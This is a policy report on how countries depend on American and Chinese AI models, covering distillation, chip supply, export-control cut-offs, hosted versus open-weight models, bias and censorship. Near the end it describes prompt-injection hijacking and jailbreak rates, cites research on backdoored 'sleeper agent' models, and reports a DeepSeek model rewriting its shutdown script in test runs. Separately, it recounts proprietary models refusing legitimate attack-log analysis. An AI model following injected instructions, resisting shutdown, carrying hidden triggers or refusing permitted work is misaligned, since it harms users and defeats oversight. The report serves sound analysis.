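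The Chinese officials have a point. Distillation is legal and common, and Stanford researchers used it in 2023 to make Alpaca, an open model trained on the outputs of a closed one. The stronger American complaint concerns how some companies get the outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors, and Anthropic says that Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around this. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by an American think tank in October 2026, collects Anthropic's figures:

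| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

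The timing somewhat supports the second view. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, as SCSP charts it, the American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek has by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's figures, and Alibaba's are from April to June 2026, long after most of the narrowing. But the figures cover only Claude, and DeepSeek may have relied on OpenAI's models instead, so they don't rule out that distillation was important for R1.

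The volume of text is also modest. If each of Alibaba's exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 29 billion, or 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens in DeepSeek-V3's training data. Long agent tasks might raise that to a few percent. A small amount of very good data can still improve a model a great deal at the end of training, especially in coding and reasoning, but the developer first needs chips to train a capable model.

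Distillation therefore probably explains part of the narrowing, but the public evidence doesn't show that it was the main cause. It is also a poor way to take the lead. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

### Is two a stable number?

At the end of 2026, arguably only one country was at the frontier by performance, but two clearly were by the number of large models released. Other countries could more easily develop models somewhat behind the frontier than at it, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance is falling while the cost of reaching the newest level is rising.

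Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the price of running AI models at a given level of performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. That figure excludes training, but training a model to last year's level should also get cheaper, since latecomers can copy methods that the leaders found by expensive trial and error. A country content to be a year or two behind may find its own model increasingly affordable.

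Catching up completely is harder because the leaders' spending is growing so quickly. Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. If a new competitor matched Anthropic's spending this year and then doubled it, the competitor would still be spending only half as much as Anthropic a year later. Vipra and Korinek also warned that if models learned to improve themselves, lasting advantages would go only to companies that invested even more at the start. Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's model development tasks, so self-improvement is no longer hypothetical. It could widen the leaders' advantage over China as well as over everyone else.

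Spending growth of this kind can't continue indefinitely. If investors became unwilling to keep funding it, or larger models stopped being much better, the leaders would slow down and others would have time to catch up. South Korea, which ranks third in number of notable models, would be one of the countries better placed to do so.

### Suppliers outside the two countries

Neither the United States nor China can make frontier AI chips alone. TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, mostly in Taiwan, although a factory in the United States began operating in 2025. TSMC also does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory. The memory comes from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. Chipmakers need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines.

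American companies can buy from all of these suppliers, but allied export controls keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, and American rules limit what TSMC may make for Chinese customers. According to Stewart's summary of Epoch's research, China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain.

China has some leverage in return. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, and it banned exports to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu explains that the price is a minor concern because gallium makes up such a small share of a chip's cost that even a tenfold price rise would hardly affect the price of the chip. But a manufacturer that can't get any gallium can't make the chips that need it.

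Taiwan and the Netherlands control steps in chip production that every frontier developer depends on, yet neither has a notable AI model for 2025. Either government could interrupt the supply of chips to the rest of the world, at great cost to its own economy, but would still have to get its AI models from abroad.

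## Relying on hosted models run by foreign companies

Suppose a labour ministry in a country with no frontier model of its own uses a hosted American model to check a draft regulation for contradictions. The ministry's software sends the text to the supplier's API with a key that identifies the account. The supplier's servers check the key, screen the request for forbidden uses, pick a model, run it, count the tokens for the bill and send back the answer. They may also keep a copy of the text. At almost every step, the supplier or its government can change the terms without asking the ministry.

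Most of these terms changed for one model within a month in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and shut it off for every customer on 12 June, after an order from the US government. It restored the model on 1 July with a stricter filter and, for many subscribers, a new way of paying.

### Getting an account

Suppliers decide which countries they serve. OpenAI began blocking API requests from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region such as China. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore therefore can't get an account, though other companies in Singapore can. Anthropic's reason was that Chinese law can oblige such companies to share data with the intelligence services.

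These limits probably work better against a ministry than against a competitor. A ministry that wants a contract and technical support has to apply in its own name, while a competitor can use fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing.

The US government first tried to control exports of trained models with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it later abandoned. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with exceptions for close allies. It would have made little difference to the ministry even if it had been in force, because API customers never receive the weights.

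In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for releasing new models. Under the scheme, developers can offer the US government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), so a ministry outside that set could not have bought access.

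### Price, permitted uses and model version

When Fable 5 returned, subscribers to several of Anthropic's plans could use up to half of their weekly usage limit on it until 7 July. After that they needed usage credits, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A ministry with a fixed annual budget might find such a change awkward, but raising prices seems to be the weakest way for a supplier to put pressure on customers, because several developers compete for them and the price of a given level of performance is falling fast. A price rise would most affect customers that have built their software around one model and would need months to switch.

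A supplier's usage policy sets out what customers may ask for. Anthropic enforces its policy partly with classifiers, small AI systems that detect and block forbidden requests and answers. It set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones. After the June order, Anthropic worked with the US government on a further classifier that blocks the technique behind the order in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks ordinary coding and debugging more often. A ministry that checks its own software for security flaws would probably notice the extra blocking. Foreign governments seem to have had no say in the change.

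When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. A ministry that chooses Fable 5 may therefore receive some answers from a different model. Suppliers also retire old versions. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, on the day it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers within days because so many users had complained. API customers kept GPT-4o at the time, but API versions have end dates too. If a ministry has tested one version on thousands of benefit decisions, the results may not hold for its replacement.

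### Data under foreign law

Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days so that its staff can study attempts to get past the model's safeguards. The company admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the policy hurt its standing with customers. If the ministry enters an unpublished regulation into the model, the text stays on an American company's servers for a month.

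Using a foreign company's model on local servers gives less protection than many buyers assume. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant or similar order can make an American provider hand over data that it controls, even if the data centre is in Frankfurt. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval, though he added that this had never happened. Encryption doesn't solve the problem, because the provider normally has to decrypt the text before the model can process it.

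Private lawsuits can have a similar effect. In May 2025 a federal court in New York, hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September. OpenAI said it did not affect enterprise customers or API customers with a zero-retention agreement. It would still have covered the draft if it had been pasted into an official's personal ChatGPT account, even if the ministry's own contract was exempt.

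A hosted Chinese model raises the same problem under Chinese law, since DeepSeek's privacy policy provides for storing data in China. How much this matters depends on the text a government sends to the model. American officials might be very interested in that government's position in trade talks with the United States, but they have little reason to want its draft regulation on workplace safety. A court can also forbid the supplier to tell the customer about a request for data.

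### The order to withdraw Fable 5

In a letter that arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring Fable 5, or its less restricted version Mythos 5, to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter and adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

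The letter also covered "deemed exports", the US legal term for giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States. Foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff therefore had to stop using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

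Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the tests, several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the order kept foreign ministries from using Fable 5 but denied attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check.

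American organisations regained access first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of them, and four days later it withdrew the controls altogether. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributes the withdrawal to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger of the models reaching the wrong users. According to Sobhan, Anthropic had agreed to detect and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

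Foreign customers went without Fable 5 for 19 days. For most of them the damage was probably small, because the order covered only two models, and Opus 4.8 remained available throughout. Some European lawmakers nevertheless spoke of an American "kill switch". The public record doesn't suggest that Washington wanted to pressure any foreign government in June, but a government that wanted to do so could use the same kind of letter.

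A future order might also be easier to sustain. American customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, which gave the government a domestic reason to settle quickly. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. With such controls, a supplier could cut off foreigners but keep serving Americans, which would remove most of the domestic pressure to restore access.

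### China's draft export controls

At about the same time, in June 2026, Chinese officials consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restrictions of their own, which would limit foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to Knobloch, in *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models*. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reported that the talks covered both open and closed models, including unreleased ones.

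A much narrower proposal followed on 16 October. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48 of 2026), China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The government would ban exports of some, such as AI-driven generation of malicious code, and require licences for others, such as AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities.

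For foreign users the decisive question is whether restricted technology leaves China. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, give the ministry's answers for different kinds of use:

| How a restricted Chinese model reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website, app or online software service | No export licence |
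| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | No export licence |
| On servers abroad in the developer's own cloud | Automatic licence possible |
| Through local deployment abroad in other cases | Export licence |
| As a new open-source release | Automatic licence |

The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The ministry also expects most AI technologies to remain freely exportable.

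The draft is almost the reverse of Lutnick's letter, which stopped foreigners from using two hosted models. China would supervise transfers of the technology itself but not hosted use. The labour ministry could therefore get a restricted Chinese model more easily through an API than on its own servers, but the ministry's data would go to a Chinese company, which could end the service at any time. This arrangement suits Beijing commercially because Chinese companies can keep selling abroad, and it leaves the government more influence over foreign users than a transfer would.

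Consultation on the draft catalogue closed on 15 November, but a registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register before they sell or license any listed technology abroad, stating the recipient, country, intended use and expected price. They must judge for themselves whether a technology is listed, according to ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, so the requirement has not stopped exports so far, though it does give the government a record of which technologies go to whom.

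### Estimating the cost of a cut-off

In 2026 the UK Cabinet Office asked for an estimate of what the country would lose if British users could no longer access frontier models. No estimate appears to have been published.

The official figures for AI's total benefit are a poor substitute for an estimate of what Britain would lose if foreign companies cut off access to their hosted models. The British government now expects AI to add £120 billion by 2030, according to *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (Stan, 2026). The AI minister acknowledged that an earlier figure of £400 billion came from a report that Google had commissioned. Even the lower figure would greatly overstate the loss from a cut-off, because British users would still have older models, open-weight models and anything they had built themselves.

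A better estimate would compare the frontier model with the best remaining alternative:

L = (v₁ − v₂) × T + S

where L is the loss, v₁ is the value of the frontier model per week, v₂ is the value of the alternative per week, T is the length of the cut-off in weeks and S is the one-off cost of switching. Suppose that a department saves £1 million a week with a frontier model and could save £800,000 with the alternative, and that switching costs £2 million. A three-week cut-off would cost £600,000 in lost savings and £2 million for the switch. The lost savings would overtake the cost of switching only after ten weeks.

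In this invented example, a department would do better to wait out a cut-off of up to two weeks than to switch, if it could manage without a model for that long. After two weeks, waiting would lose it more than the £2 million. But nobody knew on 12 June whether the order would last three weeks or three years. A department that had already connected and tested a second model would have a much lower S and could switch the same day.

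The answer also depends on which models the user loses. If one company withdraws one model, v₂ is the value of a close rival. If the United States cut Britain off from every American model, v₂ might be the value of a much weaker open-weight model. An official estimate would need to report these cases separately, since the results could easily differ tenfold.

### Armed forces

A labour ministry can tolerate losing access to a model for 19 days, but an army that has built the model into its planning or intelligence work may not be able to. A supplier is also likely to restrict many of the army's tasks.

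The best-known procurement dispute over a hosted model was between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which was using Anthropic's model Claude for classified work. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave the department six months to phase it out. In March the department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026).

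The Defense Department had more influence over Anthropic than any foreign defence ministry could expect. It was a major customer, its government regulated the company, and other American laboratories were willing to take over the work. It still could not get the two limits removed, and the length of the phase-out suggests that replacing the model took considerable work. A foreign defence ministry in the same position would have to accept the supplier's terms or find another supplier, quite possibly one with similar terms.

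A supplier can also enforce its policy against a foreign army after the contract is signed. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, and Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. According to the newspaper, the intelligence unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere, which a customer can't do with a hosted model.

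This case also suggests that supplier control can have benefits, since many people would want a company to refuse to help with mass surveillance. From the army's point of view, though, a foreign company is deciding which operations the army can carry out, and the company's employees, shareholders or home government may influence that decision.

In March 2025 the United States used such control over a partner at war, suspending Ukraine's access to a commercial satellite image service for about a week while pressing Kyiv to enter peace talks. A hosted model that reads those images or drafts plans from them would be just as easy to suspend. Lutnick's letter made no exception for allies, so a British or Japanese officer counted as a foreign person.

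Armies can ask to run a copy of the model in their own secure data centre, which protects their data and prevents an instant shutdown. The supplier would still control updates and support, and exporting the copy could require a licence. For work that can't stop, the more basic precaution is probably to keep staff who can do it without the model.

### What a regulator can learn

When a ministry uses a model hosted by a foreign company, a regulator in the ministry's country can send questions to the model and study the answers. The regulator can't inspect the weights or training data, and it may not be able to confirm which version it is testing. For anything else, it depends on what the company discloses.

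*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their flagship model, from the sources of its training data to its effects on the economy. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each.

The size of the fall is uncertain because the researchers rewrote many indicators for 2025 and had to collect the information themselves for six companies that did not submit reports. But some companies became more secretive. The Israeli company AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its flagship model's training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

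The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how customers use the models and the effects of that use. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model. If a supplier reports that its model answers 90% of legal questions correctly, a regulator can't tell how many of those questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. The regulator would have to test the model on new questions and keep them secret.

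Hosted models are documented at least as well as downloadable ones from the big developers. The published group averages imply a mean score of about 40 for Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, compared with 30 for DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all release open-weight models. However, a regulator can examine an open-weight model directly when its documents are poor. IBM's score suggests that secrecy is mostly a choice, although IBM has less to lose by publishing its methods than a company at the frontier.

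Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than the others, mainly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. This is weak evidence that regulation works, since more open companies may also be more willing to sign. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and access for evaluations, and few companies would want to leave the EU market to avoid these demands. If a smaller country demanded the same, companies might withdraw their services there.

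In January 2025, the Italian data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then imposed its main sanction, a block on the service that restricted Italians' access to the model.

Some governments learn more by cooperating with suppliers. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic, but this did not keep the model available in Britain. After the June order, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, dedicated technical staff, computing power for tests and advance copies of its reports on misuse. Foreign regulators can ask for similar terms, but they have no letter like Lutnick's to back the request.

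### When competition and contracts are enough

Suppliers ordinarily have strong reasons not to cut customers off. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* points out that paying customers go elsewhere when a flagship model is frozen. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing only weeks before the export control order, with a valuation above $900 billion, and it spent much of June lobbying Washington to get its models back. China also has a reason to keep its models open. According to Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models*, restrictions could undermine Beijing's claim that its open models help poorer countries to develop.

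Buyers can reduce the remaining risk with contracts that fix prices, require notice before a version changes and forbid the supplier from keeping data. Software that works with several models lets a ministry switch suppliers within hours. Governments already rely on foreign aircraft, medicines and operating systems, mostly without trouble, which suggests that relying on a foreign model is not in itself an emergency.

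This works well against the risk of a supplier going bankrupt, raising its prices or behaving badly, but much less well when the decision comes from the supplier's government. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained why in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can collect information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

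Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based service that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained data from SWIFT to trace terrorist funding. In 2012, after heavy American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions. SWIFT had little commercial reason to do either. Farrell and Newman argue that to use a hub this way, a state needs both the hub on its territory and laws and institutions that can make the hub's owner comply.

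The CLOUD Act gives the US government a legal route to data held by American companies that host models. The government can also cut off access to the models, as it did in June 2026, when an export control letter from the Commerce Department made two of them unavailable within hours. Anthropic lost revenue as a result, but the department bore none of that loss. A contract would not have protected customers, since a supplier can't lawfully promise to ignore its own government.

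Using several suppliers also helps less than it seems to when they share a government. If each of n suppliers has a chance p of failing in a given year for its own reasons, and there is a chance g that a government order stops all of them, the chance of losing every supplier in that year is

P = g + (1 − g) × pⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk from each supplier (p) is 5% and the government risk (g) is 2%. Without the government risk, adding a second supplier would cut the chance of losing everything from 5% to 0.25%. With it, the chance is about 2.2% with two suppliers and 2.0% with three. Adding more American suppliers can never bring the chance below g. Adding a Chinese or European supplier could, though at the end of 2026 that would mean accepting a weaker model.

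The ministry is less dependent on its model than a bank is on SWIFT. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, so a rival network with few members is nearly useless. A model's usefulness to the ministry doesn't depend on what other ministries use, and a weaker replacement would still find contradictions, though fewer of them. Most of the hub-like power in AI may lie with the cloud companies that host the models, since moving a ministry's files and software is far harder than changing an API. Chatham House describes most countries' cloud computing as almost entirely dependent on American providers.

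A foreign company can withdraw a hosted model faster than most other foreign technology can be withdrawn. A country can stockpile medicines and fly an imported aircraft for months without new parts, but it loses access to a hosted model the day the owner turns it off. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model is the closest equivalent to a stockpile, which is one reason Chatham House considers relying on foreign open models significantly better than relying on foreign proprietary ones.

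## Running foreign open-weight models at home

In July 2026 the US government's CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model, without help from its developer, Z.ai. Staff downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, ran it on CAISI's own cloud servers and reproduced the scores Z.ai had published for two tests. They sent nothing to Z.ai's API, so the company could not see their questions, refuse to answer them or change the model during the tests.

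The labour ministry could do the same, because the program that runs the weights doesn't have to contact the developer. If the ministry has tested one version on thousands of benefit decisions, it can keep that version for ten years. It can also train the model further and choose its own filters.

In July 2026, Hugging Face needed to analyse the logs of an attack in which experimental OpenAI models had broken into its systems. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), leading proprietary models refused to do this because their safeguards misclassified the work as hacking. Hugging Face's staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

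When a ministry downloads a foreign model's weights, a foreign company has already chosen the training data and shaped the model's behaviour. The ministry also still depends on that company, or another like it, for a better version.

### Chips, licences and training data

Running a model can be expensive even if its weights are free. CAISI used a version of GLM-5.2 that stores each weight in eight bits, or one byte. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the ministry would need at least five of them, and more to serve many users at once. The mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic for each token, but the whole model normally has to be in memory.

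MiniMax-M4 has 2.7 trillion parameters, so its weights alone would fill the memory of 20 H200 GPUs. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that the hardware needed to run the most capable open models at full capacity costs millions of dollars.

A ministry without its own chips can rent them, but renting from an American cloud company brings back some of the risks of a hosted model. Buying chips avoids those risks, though some countries need an American export licence to get them.

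Open-weight models come with different licence terms. DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This licence lets anyone use, change and sell the product as long as they keep the copyright notice. It excludes no country or purpose and has no end date. Meta's terms for Llama 4 are stricter and do not give companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models. A developer can enforce such terms only in court, since it has no technical means of stopping people from running a copy they have already downloaded.

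Developers of open-weight models increasingly keep their training data secret. The Decoder reports that nearly 80% of popular models on Hugging Face came with information about their training data in 2022, but only 39% did in 2025. A regulator that has a model's weights can run as many tests as it likes in private, but it can't easily find out whether the model learned from its citizens' medical records unless it also has the training data. If it lacks the training code as well, it can't rebuild the model to correct a fault at the source.

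### Answers on disputes between the United States and China

Models from different countries give different answers to political questions. For *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), Guey, Zhang and colleagues tested five Chinese models, five American ones and one from Mistral on seven topics in US-China relations. They asked each model about each topic in English and Mandarin, with two opposite framings in each language, and repeated every version 64 times, for a total of 19,712 responses.

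The two framings are there because some models tend to agree with whatever they read. One item stated that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it. The reversed item stated that it would do more to undermine stability. The researchers scored each answer from −2 to +2, with the signs arranged so that negative always means pro-China and positive pro-US. If a is a model's average score on the original items and r its average on the reversed ones, then

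net bias = (a + r) / 2

A model that agrees with both statements about Taiwan scores +1 and −1, for a net bias of zero, while a model that agrees with the first and disagrees with the second scores +1 on both, for a net bias of +1.

All five Chinese models came out pro-China, with an average of −0.75. DeepSeek's model was the furthest from neutral at −1.19 and Z.ai's the closest at −0.35. The American models averaged +0.12 and ranged from −0.28 for Google's Gemini to +0.52 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Mistral's model scored +0.05. The gap between the two groups depended heavily on the topic:

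| Topic | American models | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | +0.82 | −0.68 | 1.50 |
| Xinjiang | +0.19 | −0.99 | 1.18 |
| South China Sea | +0.14 | −0.94 | 1.08 |
| Belt and Road Initiative | +0.23 | −0.72 | 0.95 |
| Technology and semiconductors | +0.87 | +0.03 | 0.84 |
| Trade and tariffs | −0.39 | −0.77 | 0.38 |
| Dollar dominance and BRICS | −1.02 | −1.16 | 0.14 |

The language of the question mattered about as much as the model's origin. All 11 models were more pro-China in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 on average. If both groups shifted by about that much, American models questioned in Mandarin and Chinese models questioned in English would each score around −0.3. Switching from English to Portuguese moved the scores by only 0.12, so most of the Mandarin effect probably comes from Chinese-language training text rather than from using a foreign language.

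Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so hostility to China probably doesn't explain the result. But the sample is small, with two models from OpenAI and one from each of the other developers. Several of the 11 are small, cheap versions, so the study can't separate the effect of a country from that of a company's training methods or a model's size. The two groups' results don't overlap, which is fairly good evidence of a difference, but five models on each side are too few to show how large the difference is among Chinese and American models generally.

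The test also has limits. The models had to choose between four options with no middle position, and refusals and balanced answers both scored zero. ByteDance's model gave such answers on 80% of the Belt and Road questions. The scale does not measure accuracy, so an answer scored as pro-China can be correct. The researchers used hosted models, whose owners may add filters that a downloaded copy lacks. They did not test the work a labour ministry would mostly want done, such as checking a draft for contradictions.

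### Censorship and further training

CAISI has measured political censorship more directly, by comparing models' answers with a list of Chinese Communist Party talking points. It found that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of the talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A ministry that uses the model in Spanish might therefore hardly notice the censorship, which would be much more common if its staff asked questions in Chinese.

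The media watchdog NewsGuard reported a much higher figure, finding that many Chinese models repeated or failed to correct pro-Chinese false claims 60% of the time. The two results are compatible because NewsGuard asked only about claims it had already identified as false, and it counted failures to correct them as well as repetition.

Further training can apparently remove much of the censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further on answers about some 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity said the new version answered questions on these topics freely and reasoned as well as the original.

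Rager and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller version of R1 1776 in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. They found that it resisted censorship, but a compressed copy again refused requests in line with the party's positions. Compression stores each weight with fewer bits so the model needs less memory, and many organisations that run models themselves rely on it. A ministry should therefore test the exact copy it plans to use.

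Refusals are also easier to remove than slanted answers. A refusal is easy to spot, and developers can edit the weights to suppress it. If a model has learned a one-sided account of a border dispute from thousands of documents, someone has to notice the slant and then write better answers to train on. The original developer's choices remain in place on any subject that nobody at the ministry thought to check.

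### Misuse and hijacking

Hijacking should worry the ministry more than misuse. According to CAISI, in a hijacking attack someone hides instructions in a document or email that an AI agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. An agent that reads job-seekers' letters could send the ministry's files to a stranger, even though the model runs on the ministry's own machines and its developer can't see the ministry's data.

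In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get past a model's safeguards), the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

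GLM-5.2, released nine months later, resisted hijacking much better. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it, and none succeeded. When an automated system kept designing new attacks, the model was harder to hijack than other open-weight models but easier than the American closed models. Poor resistance to hijacking was therefore a weakness of particular Chinese models, not all of them.

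In misuse tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when asked to develop working exploits as an agent. This mainly endangers other people, since a ministry's own staff are unlikely to use its model for cyberattacks, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals anyway.

A downloaded model comes without the filters on the developer's servers. In a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down in 40% of runs without those filters and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews. A ministry that runs the model itself has to build its own filters and hire people to maintain them.

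CAISI's tests have a political purpose as well as a technical one. In the announcement of the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Nine months later, his order cut foreign customers off from Fable 5. The measurements are still useful, and CAISI's favourable results for GLM-5.2 suggest that its staff are not just looking for faults in Chinese models.

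### Behaviour hidden in the weights

A developer could in principle train a model to behave well until a particular cue appears and then do something harmful. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere showed this in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) by training models to write safe code in ordinary conditions and insecure code when the cue appeared. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models.

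That experiment shows that planting such behaviour is possible and that ordinary tests could miss it, but not that any company has done so. There seems to be no public evidence of a planted backdoor in a major Chinese open-weight model, though this is only mildly reassuring because one would be hard to find.

The closest known case is probably a side effect of political training. In November 2025, researchers at the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws about 19% of the time. When the researchers said in the request that the code was for an industrial system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27%. They ran the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's servers can't explain the result. They thought DeepSeek probably hadn't intended it, and that the model had learned to associate topics like Tibet with something negative.

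A ministry can reduce these risks without knowing whether a backdoor exists. It can keep the model off the internet, limit which files an agent may open, and have people or other software check the code it writes. These precautions also help against hijacking and make sense for American models too.

### Limits on open releases in 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that makes it harder to release the weights of its most capable models. It will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describe three tiers:

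| The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety tests |
| At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an internal committee |
| At or above the frontier | The same approval, and documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

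Models are therefore easiest to release when they add the least to what people can already download. But the tiers depend on dangerous abilities, so a model could be much better at drafting regulations and still be in the lowest tier. The policy may hardly affect a labour ministry, but the model a cyber defence agency most wants could stay closed. DeepSeek also set these rules itself and can change them.

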